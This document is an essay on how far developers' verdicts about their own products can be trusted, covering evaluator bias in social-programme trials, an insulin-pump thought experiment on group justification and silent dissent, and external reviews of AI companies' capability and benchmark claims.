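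For the violence tools, Singh and colleagues found that neither better training of raters nor closer agreement between them explained the designers' advantage. The test was weak, since only 37 of the 104 samples came with a report of training in the tool and only 56 with a measure of agreement. Once they accounted for the type of offence and the ages and ethnic mix of the people assessed, the designers' advantage was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard, though it didn't shrink. Designers may have tried their tools on the kinds of people the tools were built for. If so, they could fairly object to outsiders using the tools on other kinds of people.

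The designers of two of these tools had already defended themselves against an earlier review, which had found that studies with a designer among the authors reported a correlation of 0.37 between a tool's scores and later offending, compared with 0.28 for independent studies. The designers, who had a stake in the result, reanalysed the research on their own tools, adding unpublished studies and removing overlapping samples, and found that their own studies had reported no better results than other people's.

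That is no reason to ignore the reanalysis, because both corrections are sensible and other researchers can repeat them. Singh and colleagues had better objections, such as that the designers didn't test the difference statistically. Adding unpublished studies also can't rule out one form of the cynical explanation. If designers tend not to publish their poor results, including those results would make the gap disappear.

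### Disappointing results that nobody publishes

Singh and colleagues found the designers' advantage in journal articles but not in theses, reports and conference papers. Only two of the designers' samples came from outside the journals, so this is weak evidence of publication bias by itself, but research in other fields supports it. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that education developers withhold disappointing findings. They note that an independent researcher usually has a government or foundation expecting a report, whereas a developer who paid for a study can decide not to release it. Oostrom found that publication bias was important in the drug trials, and thinks that registering trials in advance may overcome the sponsors' advantage.

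A developer may evaluate its programme several times and publish only the favourable results. Each published study may be honest, and checking it more carefully won't reveal the results that were left out. This selection can also mislead the developer's own staff if they see only the studies that somebody thought worth writing up.

The Education Endowment Foundation, which funds trials in English schools, tries to prevent bias by appointing independent evaluators, publishing each trial's plan beforehand and publishing every result. Its paper *Do EEF trials meet the new ‘gold standard’?* reports that two evaluations fell through because the developer would not accept an independent evaluator. A school deciding what to buy might reasonably count such a refusal against the programme, although a developer can refuse because it honestly expects the test to be unfair.

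Readers often can't tell that a tool's maker was involved in a study of it. Designers or translators of the tools co-wrote 25 of the studies that Singh and colleagues reviewed, and none of the 25 disclosed this as a conflict of interest. Six of the sixteen journals concerned asked for such disclosures in their instructions to authors.

### Evaluators who want a programme to fail

Sherman and Strang object that Eisner looks for bias in one direction only. An independent evaluator may come to see the people running a programme as opponents, as a prosecutor may see a defendant, or may expect a negative finding to attract more attention than a positive one. An evaluator who hopes for another contract from the agency that paid for the study may instead favour the programme. Sherman and Strang propose that reviewers check both developers and independent evaluators for bias in either direction.

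One of their examples is an experiment in Kansas City in the 1970s, in which independent evaluators reported that preventive police patrols had no effect on crime. Sherman had pointed out that robbery changed a good deal with the level of patrol, but that the experiment covered only fifteen patrol beats, too few for the change to reach statistical significance. By their account, the finding misled the field for almost two decades, until a trial with 110 crime hot spots found that patrols did have an effect. The case shows that independent evaluators can be badly wrong about a programme, but not that they wanted to be, since people with no stake also commonly mistake a lack of proof for proof of no effect.

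Their main counter-example is their own work on restorative justice, in which offenders meet their victims to discuss the crime. They analysed four trials in Canberra themselves. Other researchers analysed eight more, seven in Britain and one in Indianapolis. Each trial measured how often offenders were convicted again within two years.

| | Four trials analysed by Sherman and Strang | Eight trials analysed by others |
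|---|---|---|
| Average effect (negative means fewer reconvictions) | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.16 to 0.16 | −0.29 to −0.09 |

The overall effect of zero is an average of very different results. Reconvictions rose by nearly half among young property offenders and drink-drivers and fell by about half among violent young offenders. Although Sherman and Strang had an interest in the programme, they also looked for harm by analysing Aboriginal offenders separately. They found that arrests rose by more than 300% in the restorative justice group but not among those who went to court. None of the independent evaluators reported trying such a comparison.

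The exception is real but weaker than the table suggests. The difference between the two averages is about twice its standard error, so chance alone would produce one that large roughly one time in twenty. Police leadership in Canberra also kept changing, whereas the other sites were more stable and competent. The Canberra trials used restorative justice in place of prosecution, while many of the others added it to the normal process. Sherman and Strang admit all this.

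The line between developer and independent evaluator is also blurred. In Canberra, Sherman told the police that he was the independent evaluator, and he and Strang only later decided that Eisner's definition might make them developers. In Britain they were the developers, and Joanna Shapland of Sheffield University was the independent evaluator. In her draft report, she measured how many offenders were reconvicted. Sherman suggested that she also count how often they were reconvicted, and pool the seven trials. This produced the headline finding, a 27% fall in reconvictions. His reasons may well have been good, and Shapland was free to reject his suggestions, but the best evidence that independent evaluators judged the programme more favourably than its developers did came partly from a developer's advice.

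Sherman and Strang instead conclude that a reviewer sorting studies into developers' and outsiders' would have had to guess, because almost none of this history appeared in their published reports. That is a fair criticism of every comparison in this field. However, random sorting errors would usually hide a difference between the two groups' results and are unlikely to create one.

### When a maker says that outsiders used it badly

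Olds argues against separating developers from evaluators too early, and he has a stake in the question. He developed the Nurse–Family Partnership, which sends nurses to visit poor mothers during pregnancy and their children's first years, and his team ran all three of its American trials, in Elmira, Memphis and Denver. In his view, a complex programme takes years to get right, and a premature independent test could end one that would eventually have worked. He also doubts that people would do this work if they couldn't find out for themselves whether it was succeeding.

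Olds's record gives some reason to believe him. His team turned down an early invitation from the US Surgeon General's office to spread a diluted version of the programme. The team also reported that the visits did not prevent child maltreatment where there was domestic violence, and it would not use a finding to guide public policy unless the finding appeared in at least two of the three trials. These choices were to the programme's disadvantage, so they are stronger evidence than a statement of good intentions would be. For other countries, Olds recommends a randomized trial by an independent local team before anyone funds the programme on a large scale.

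In the United States, the developer thought an independent evaluation was important but was unsure when it should happen. He wisely left that decision to other people, since a developer who controls the timing could postpone the evaluation indefinitely and never be shown to be wrong.

The same danger arises when developers complain that outsiders used a programme badly. The complaint is sometimes true, as it may have been with Project ALERT, but a developer can make it about any disappointing trial. If the only evidence of bad use is the bad result, the developer is reasoning like the diner who decides that his friend must have miscalculated because she got $45. The complaint needs support from outside the disputed result. The developer could write down beforehand what counts as proper use, and let somebody who doesn't know the outcomes judge which sites met that standard. If the well-run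 sites did markedly better, the complaint deserves some weight. If they did no better, or worse, as with Reconnecting Youth, the developer should drop it.

A developer also has to apply the same standard to its own trials, examining delivery whether they succeed or fail. Otherwise it will find reasons to discount its failures but not its successes. The gap between developers' and independent results also appears with pills, and seems partly due to unpublished studies, so a developer should expect poor delivery to explain only part of a disagreement with outsiders until it has evidence of how large that part is.

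Suppose a developer is right that an independent trial had disappointing results because the programme was poorly delivered, and that it works well when the developer trains the staff and visits every month. The developer can then reasonably keep believing that the programme works when delivered properly. But a school that must run it with its own teachers and without those visits needs to know whether it will work under those conditions, and the independent trial may be better evidence of that.

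## What a development team knows that outsiders do not

When outsiders doubt a product, its developers often answer that they know it better. They are frequently right, but a team can know its product better in several ways, and only one of those ways gives the kind of justification that Pittard describes.

Suppose a team has developed an insulin pump. Its software calculates each dose, and an overdose can kill. The team believes the pump is safe, but some hospital doctors disagree.

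### Four kinds of advantage

The team might claim any of these advantages over the doctors:

| Advantage | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence the team could share but hasn't | Unpublished records of laboratory tests |
| Evidence the team can't share | Patients' medical files, a supplier's trade secret, details of a weakness that a hacker could exploit |
| Practical skill with the system | An engineer can hear when a motor is about to stall |
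| Insight into an argument | An engineer sees that, given how the pump works, no software fault could cause a large overdose |

Doctors who haven't seen the test records or medical files have less evidence than the team, so they are not its peers on this question, however good they are at assessing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical theist who somehow knows that theists have more evidence than everyone else. Other people's disbelief would give her no reason to think she had reasoned badly.

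The doctors can agree that the team has evidence they lack without conceding that the pump is safe. The team therefore has a reason to trust itself that doesn't depend on its side of the dispute, so its justification isn't partisan. But the doctors may also know things the team doesn't, for example about patients whose pumps failed at home. And if the team shows them all its records and they still disagree, it can no longer explain the disagreement by saying they lack its evidence.

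What the doctors should infer from the team's silence depends on whether the team is free to share its evidence. Suppose they think that the test records are as likely to be favourable as unfavourable, and that the team would publish favourable records 90% of the time and unfavourable ones 20% of the time. If the team publishes nothing, the probability that the records are favourable falls from 0.5 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 0.11. If the law forbids publication either way, the probability stays at 0.5. A team with bad results therefore has a motive to call them confidential, and the doctors should ask who decided that they were.

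Outsiders can also check skill. The engineer could listen to fifty motors, some of them about to stall, and the doctors could count how often she was right. A good score would give them a neutral reason to trust her ear. However, her skill may make the pump safer in her hands than in a patient's, because she stops it when the motor sounds wrong and a sleeping patient can't. Similarly, makers may deliver a programme better than the schools that buy it.

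Insight is the only one of these advantages that fits Pittard's account. Suppose the pump has a mechanical stop meant to keep it from giving more than five units of insulin in an hour. The software can only make the motor turn, and the motor can't turn past the stop. The engineer concludes that while the stop holds, no software fault can make the pump exceed that limit. A doctor who is just as good at reading technical drawings studies the same ones and thinks a fault might get round the stop. If the engineer stays confident because she sees that her conclusion follows, she is relying on disputed reasoning, as Sierra did in the Monty Hall case. But she can write her argument down, so she has less excuse than van Inwagen had for claiming an insight she can't pass on.

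### Can anyone just see that a pump is safe?

The engineer can see by insight what follows if the stop holds, but not that the pump is safe. Pittard describes rational insight as a priori, and nobody can discover just by thinking that the stop won't snap or that the factory fitted it. The engineer needs tests to find that out, so she must again rely on evidence and skill.

People can also have insight into how strongly evidence supports a claim. Suppose the team has run the pump for 1,000 hours without a fault. If faults occur at random once every 10,000 hours on average, the chance of such a run is about 90%. If they occur once every 1,000 hours, the chance is still about 37%. The clean run is only about two and a half times as likely at the lower rate, so someone who began with a credence of 0.5 in each rate should raise their credence in the lower one to about 0.71. A doctor might see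 this even if the team, proud of its record, does not. Knowing a product well doesn't give its developers any special claim to this sort of insight.

The team and the doctors could agree on that arithmetic and still reach different conclusions. If the team starts with a credence of 0.9 in the lower fault rate, the same test raises it to about 0.96. Their disagreement is probably not fundamental in Pittard's sense, because both starting figures probably come from experience with other pumps, which the two sides can compare. When a device is unlike anything before it, they have less to compare, and more depends on what each person finds plausible. Pittard's account leaves the most room for insight in such a case, but a developer's hopes also have the most influence there, because there is little evidence to check them against.

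Calling a pump safe also involves values, because every pump carries some risk and "safe" partly means that the risks are worth taking. If Pittard is right that emotional experience can help people see what matters, patients and the parents of diabetic children may be the best judges of this, because they know what a night of dangerously low blood sugar is like. Some of the engineers may know this too, but not from developing the pump.

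### Sixteen colleagues who agree

The team may add that all sixteen of its engineers independently judged the pump safe. Their agreement is weaker evidence of safety the more likely they are to make the same mistakes.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources whose errors are related is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. Suppose *n* people estimate how often the pump will fail. Their estimates are equally accurate, with an error variance of *s*², and *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of:

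*s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *m* independent estimates would have an error variance of *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions, in the form that Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit to Clemen and Winkler:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the sixteen engineers' errors correlate at 0.5, their opinions are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones (16 / (1 + 15 × 0.5) = 16 / 8.5), and hiring more engineers would barely raise that number.

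| Correlation between errors | 4 people | 16 people | 100 people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

An equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to the team's adds the equivalent of one independent opinion, raising the total from 1.9 to 2.9. The fifteen engineers after the first added only 0.9 between them. To get the full benefit, the team has to give the outsider's estimate about 35% of the weight. If it weights all seventeen people equally, it loses most of that benefit.

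Broomell and Budescu explain that experts' errors correlate because experts often share training, methods and data. If the laboratory's test equipment misses a certain fault, all sixteen engineers will miss it. A team may therefore gain more from a weaker judge who thinks differently than from another strong one who thinks like the rest. Suppose two judges' estimates each correlate at 0.6 with the truth and at 0.8 with each other. By a formula of Robin Hogarth's that Broomell and Budescu quote, the average of their estimates correlates at about 0.63 with the truth. Replacing one of them with a judge whose estimates correlate at only 0.5 with the truth, but at 0.3 with the remaining judge's, raises that figure to about 0.68.

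Broomell and Budescu report high correlations between real judges. When thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell, their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. But these are correlations between judgements, not errors, and two perfect forecasters would always agree without making a mistake. The figures therefore can't simply be used as *r* in the formula, and they probably overstate how often experts err together.

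The formula also overstates how reliable an interested team is, because it assumes that people are as likely to err in one direction as in the other. If all sixteen engineers want the pump to succeed and therefore underestimate its faults by a similar amount, their average will be too low by about that amount, and adding more engineers with the same bias would not correct it.

### When a team's reasons don't fit together

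People can also agree on a conclusion for reasons that undermine one another, which matters for whether the team as a whole is justified. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Epistemology of Groups*, Lackey holds that a group believes something if and only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and their combined grounds are not substantively incoherent. Operative members are roughly those with a say in what the group believes.

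Silva (2017), in *Justified Group Belief Is Evidentially Responsible*, quotes a stricter account of when a group's belief is justified. On this account, a significant percentage of the operative members must be justified in holding the belief, and their combined grounds must be coherent. In addition, if the members disclosed all their relevant evidence and discussed it rationally, as their duties require, they would find nothing that left the belief without enough support.

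Silva adapts a case of Lackey's to show why the members' own justification isn't enough. Three detectives are investigating whether someone stole a painting. The only possible thieves are three men called Hank. Each detective has strong evidence that a different Hank did it and that the other two are innocent. They tell one another only that their evidence points to a theft, so all three believe someone stole the painting. Each seems justified, but their combined evidence doesn't support a theft, because for each Hank, two of the detectives have evidence that he is innocent.

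Three engineers could likewise agree that the pump is safe while each relies on a different safeguard. The first trusts the mechanical stop but has found that the alarm and the software check both fail. The second trusts only the alarm, the third trusts only the software check, and each has found faults in the other two safeguards. Together they have evidence against all three safeguards that might make the pump safe.

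In another of Silva's cases, the detectives stop investigating after ten minutes, with good evidence that a painting was stolen. Five more minutes would have shown them that the curator had moved it for an exhibition. Lackey holds that people can lose their justification because of evidence they don't have but should have gathered. This seems right for a development team, which could otherwise protect its confidence by ending its tests early.

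Silva agrees with Lackey about these cases but not about what each member has to believe. He thinks a group can respond properly to evidence even when its members respond badly to it. For example, every member of a safety board might privately trust the pump because they like its designer, while the board approves it solely on the basis of the test records. Silva would instead require that the group have sufficient evidence, that enough of its operative members lack further evidence that undermines it, and that the group rely on it responsibly. His account is attractive because it gives more credit to good procedures, which a team can control better than its members' private motives.

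An account of group justification has to explain how one member's evidence can count against the whole group's belief. Carter argues that a widely accepted account of group knowledge can't explain how counter-evidence ever defeats such knowledge.

### The engineer who says nothing

Suppose one engineer has seen a pump's motor keep running after the software sent the stop command. At the meeting to approve the pump, the manager asks whether anyone objects, and she stays silent. The manager then reports that the team is unanimous.

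The philosopher Sanford Goldberg would say that the manager is entitled to take her silence as acceptance unless he has reason not to. Conversation is cooperative, and someone who silently rejects what she hears risks misleading the others. Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, replies that people stay silent for many other reasons. They may save their objections for matters on which others will listen, lack power, be shy, or come from a culture that discourages open dissent. They may also be tired or thinking about something else, and silence can mean disapproval as well as assent. Goldberg can treat these cases as exceptions, but Lackey answers that exceptions should be rare, and these are common.

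Lackey's objection seems especially strong in a workplace. Joshi, in *Why It's OK to Speak Your Mind*, notes that people who dissent can miss promotions and sometimes lose their jobs. Suppose the manager at first thinks each of the sixteen engineers has a 20% chance of doubting that the pump is safe, so he expects about three doubters. Then nobody speaks up. If doubters speak up 95% of the time, he should now expect only about 0.2 doubters, but if they speak up 30% of the time, he should still expect about 2.4.

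On Lackey's account of group justification, what the silent engineer saw may mean that the team isn't justified in calling the pump safe, even though nobody else knows about it, because full disclosure would have revealed it. If she is only vaguely uneasy, her silence matters less, since disclosure would add little evidence. The manager can't tell whether she saw something or is only uneasy, or even that she has a doubt.

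*The Duty to Object* (2018) describes objecting as adding an assertion to a conversation to correct the record, which a person can do even if nobody is likely to accept the assertion. The engineer could therefore do her duty by having her doubt recorded in the minutes. But Lackey also argues that objecting is a luxury not everyone has, and that a person's duty to object can depend on her social position. A junior engineer on a temporary contract may have a good excuse for her silence. The motor still ran on, though, so her excuse doesn't restore the team's justification.

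The manager could ask each engineer for a written opinion, with reasons, before the meeting. He would hear more of their doubts, and the engineers would be less likely to copy one another's mistakes. If an engineer who wanted the pump to succeed reported a fault, he should take it especially seriously, as the buyer did when the dealer's own appraiser rejected a violin.

### Owing critics an account

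A team can have good enough reasons to be justified in a belief without being able to justify it to anyone else, which means giving that person reasons she can assess. Plantinga's academic, who remembers walking in the woods, is justified in believing that he didn't steal the letter, but he can offer his colleagues little more than his word. A team that relies on confidential medical files is in a similar position. Conversely, a team might persuade the doctors with a few well-chosen test results even though its full records wouldn't justify anyone in believing that the pump is safe.

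Peter (2012), in *The procedural epistemic value of deliberation*, argues that peers who disagree are accountable to each other as well as to the truth. When peers have laid out their evidence and still disagree, each often has a reason to move towards the other's view. Peter thinks this reason comes from the other person's claim, not from the original evidence.

Peter models her view on Stephen Darwall's account of moral demands. If someone is standing on your foot, you can point out that he is causing pain, which anyone has reason to stop. You can also demand that he move, and your right to demand this gives him a further reason. Darwall thinks that reasons for belief never come ultimately from a person's authority, because they depend on what is true. Peter replies that when peers disagree, their reasons for belief do come partly from each other's authority. She concludes that peers should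 treat each other as equals, spell out their evidence and respond to what the other says. Such discussion can then have value beyond making beliefs more accurate, although she grants that accuracy is the only thing of intrinsic value in belief.

In *Conciliation without Command*, which *Synthese* accepted in 2026, Chaturvedi and Kashyap criticize this argument. They agree that peers should often concede but deny that mutual accountability explains why. They imagine a logician, Gargi, who has a credence of 0.9 that a conclusion follows from some premises. Maitreyi, an equally good logician, has a credence of 0.1. Gargi should move to 0.5. Suppose instead that Maitreyi isn't involved and Gargi learns that she herself has swallowed a drug that makes her right only half the time, however sure she feels. She should again move to 0.5, even though she isn't accountable to the drug.

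They add that a person can have reason to concede to someone who can't demand anything of her. If Gargi learned that an equally reliable colleague, now dead, had reached the opposite conclusion without knowing hers, that should trouble her as much as Maitreyi's dissent does. A peer's opinion can also be direct evidence for a particular answer. If Gargi thinks the answer to a multiple-choice problem is 28 and a peer chooses 25, she should become less sure of 28 and think 25 more likely than the options neither of them chose.

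This is convincing about why people should revise their beliefs. Peter could say that a living peer's claim adds a further reason, but Gargi ends at 0.5 with or without it, so the extra reason seems to make no difference. The critique is less damaging to Peter's claim that peers should explain themselves and respond to each other, which has no parallel in the drug example because a drug can't ask for an explanation.

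Chaturvedi and Kashyap leave room for such a duty. They draw on Will Fleisher's view that practices such as scientific research and public deliberation have rules that bind everyone who takes part. Being a co-author or a fellow scientist may entitle someone to an answer, even if answering her makes no one's beliefs more accurate. This is probably a better basis for the pump team's duty to the doctors than equal reliability, because a team that owed an account only to people as well placed as itself could reduce what it owed by telling the doctors less. A duty that comes from taking part in medical research would remain even if the team kept the doctors uninformed.

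### People who can't see the team's reasons

Patients don't usually take part in that research, and most of them couldn't assess the pump's design even if the team published it, but the team's belief can still put them at risk. An engineer who is justified in thinking the pump is safe may reasonably wear one herself. But the team needs to give other people their own reason to rely on the pump before asking them to wear it.

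Patients' reason for trusting the pump needn't be the engineer's reason. They could rely on an inspector who has seen the confidential files and promised to keep them secret, as long as the team didn't choose her for her sympathy. They could also rely on a trial in which ordinary patients with ordinary skill used the pump at home. If the case for the pump depends on an argument about its design, outside engineers can check that argument for gaps. If the team's confidence comes from an insight it can't explain to any of these people, the team may be entitled to keep its belief, but patients have only the word of an interested party.

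Peter (2016), in *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*, observes that both critics and defenders of democracy tend to judge political institutions by the quality of their decisions. She has argued instead that a democratic decision is legitimate only if people reached it through an appropriate process of deliberation. In *Epistemic norms of political deliberation* (2020), she includes advisory bodies and the public in that process as well as the decision-makers. A government that decides whether to let a company sell a pump is making a political decision, so Peter's work suggests that the decision wouldn't be legitimate just because the company was right about the pump.

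Waiting for reasons that everyone can examine is also risky, because people may die without a working pump. A patient who knows about the dispute may still choose to wear the pump because she is more afraid of her nights without it. But if it gives her too much insulin and she faints while driving, she may hit a cyclist who had no say in her choice. A public body has to weigh the cyclist's safety against the patient's need, so it needs evidence it can examine, even if the team is right about the pump.

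## AI developers' verdicts on their own models when outsiders disagree

Companies that build advanced AI models are in much the same position as the pump team, and they have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026, and investors pushed its shares 17% above the offer price, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026).

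It is less clear which verdicts serve a developer's interest. The same column raises the possibility that people who warn about AI are exaggerating its abilities in order to win relevance or funding. A developer can gain from a reputation for powerful models or for safe ones. A report that its models are improving unusually fast may please investors and alarm regulators, so it is not plainly for or against the developer's interest.

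### A survey of sixteen staff

Anthropic's own rules set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to automate AI research. In a February 2026 risk report, the company concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. Its main reason was that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The model did too well on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to show its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of sixteen of its staff.

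METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes a survey of sixteen participants. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was that this was unlikely, meaning a chance below 50%. Five participants first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its risk report then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

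One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR thought it would be more accurate to say that, after the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. It expected Anthropic to correct the report.

Even sixteen answers of "unlikely" would have shown little, because people who thought there was a 40% chance would also have ticked "unlikely", and 40% is not a very low risk. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in a percentage. Sixteen colleagues who share methods and information, like the pump's engineers, also provide less evidence than sixteen independent judges.

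Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Four people changed their answers when asked what they had meant, which suggests that the question was easy to misread or answer hastily. Some of the eleven who gave reassuring answers may have misread it too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. The result could still be skewed, just as a developer can mislead itself by investigating poor delivery only when a trial fails.

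The survey's wording leaned the same way. Staff could see from its title and opening line that it would help to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the table with the crucial question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR had also run randomized trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity, which left it sceptical that people judge such effects accurately.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's published evidence. It was persuaded largely by its own tests and by months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The evidence from public use exists only because Anthropic released the model, so it can't have justified the company's verdict in February.

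Anthropic's advantage over outsiders came mostly from private evidence and partly from skill, since people who use a model every day learn what mistakes it makes. The company shared some of this evidence with METR, including examples of those mistakes, and METR found it meaningful but not enough.

Insight into an argument mattered in one part of the dispute. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, reasoning that a model unable to automate AI research would also be unable to automate, say, weapons research. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted to see an argument for it. METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up AI research without replacing the researchers, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Both sides can write down their reasoning on these points, so neither has to rely on an insight that only it has.

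The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, an outside critic, reached a similar split verdict in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He thought Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for Opus 5.

### How fast is Anthropic speeding up?

When Opus 5 came out in July 2026, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and that it did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration attributable to AI. From August to October, METR staff worked inside the company to find out how much AI was speeding up its research.

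In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. The METR staff on the assessment, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimates differ considerably depending on who made them and which models they counted.

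| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Staff in informal polls, October 2026 | Up to 12 times |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, including Anthropic's unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, including every developer's models | 1.4 times |

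A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku system card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

METR called the staff polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by as much. For example, if AI makes staff 12 times as fast at half of the work that progress requires and no faster at the other half, the whole takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the time it took before, a speed-up of only 1.85 times. Employees' estimates could therefore be right about their own work and still be a poor guide to the company's pace. An earlier poll of 130 research staff, in March 2026, raises the same problem. According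 to gentic.news, the median answer was that a model called Mythos Preview multiplied their output by about four.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment together with Anthropic's rules and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Her reading does not show that Anthropic was wrong in July, because METR was describing October and had data on later models.

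The verdict also depends on what counts as dramatic and as attributable to AI. METR's central estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. AI alone would then account for a speed-up of roughly 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). If "dramatic" meant that AI alone had doubled the pace, that would fall short, but the top of METR's confidence interval would give about 2.4, which would qualify.

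METR's outside estimate was higher than Anthropic's published ones, and Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. That agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if METR had collected its own data, because METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research institute Epoch AI. If the index exaggerates progress, both sides' estimates will be too high. METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which might not represent research as a whole, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison.

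### An index that Claude rated

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains how Anthropic arrived at this figure, which the company calls a prototype of an R&D Automation Index. Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and placed the work on Epoch AI's scale. The scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 3 AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls leading, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

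Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. The models have no financial stake in the result, but Anthropic trained them and chose the records and the rating instructions. Distinguishing level 3 from level 4 also requires judgement, because a person can direct work more or less closely.

The February figure offers a partial check on this. Suppose the rater recognizes 90% of the work that Claude really leads and wrongly adds a fraction *f* of the rest. If the true share is *p*, then:

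reported share = 0.9*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)

If *f* were 0.2, a reported share of 26% would mean a true share of only about 9%. But a rater that lenient would have reported about 20% in February even if Claude had led nothing. The share reported that month was under 1%, so *f* can't have been much above 0.01. If *f* was the same in August, the true share was about 28%. Equal leniency in both months therefore can't explain the rise.

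However, the rater might have become more generous between February and August. By August, much more of the work may have been close to the line between levels 3 and 4, where mistakes are easiest to make. Staff may also have begun to give Claude more credit in their messages. And if Anthropic changed the model or instructions between the two months, readers can infer little about the August figure from the February one.

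Anthropic's advantage is again its private evidence. It argues that public tests can't measure how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that people need direct evidence from inside the companies. This is a good reason to examine work records, but it doesn't make the company's interpretation of them more reliable. An outside team with the same records could test that interpretation by rating a sample itself.

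### One model with two scores

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, clashed with the ARC Prize Foundation, an outside nonprofit that publishes puzzles for measuring AI, over the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test. In the test, a player has to work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar games without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes part of the low score to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of a game's record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one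 that summarizes old material instead of deleting it. With both on, Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores come from one standard method, without any provider's special settings, so that people can compare models fairly. OpenAI and ARC Prize were largely answering different questions. A customer choosing software may want to know how well a model works with its usual settings, while a researcher comparing companies may want to test every model under the same conditions.

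When OpenAI launched its next model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways and published the results for each level of reasoning effort in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
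| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI was right that the settings matter a great deal. With its settings, the model scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning effort, well above its best score on the standard harness.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, stated that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%, and disclosed the two settings in a footnote. But it compared that score with 7.8% for Sol, which came from the standard harness. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the like-for-like figures are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. That is still an enormous improvement.

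The same table lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. Strands Agents' developers, who have a stake in showing that their harness works, claim it raised Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. If they are right, Astra's 99.9% does not show that Astra is better at these games than Opus 5.

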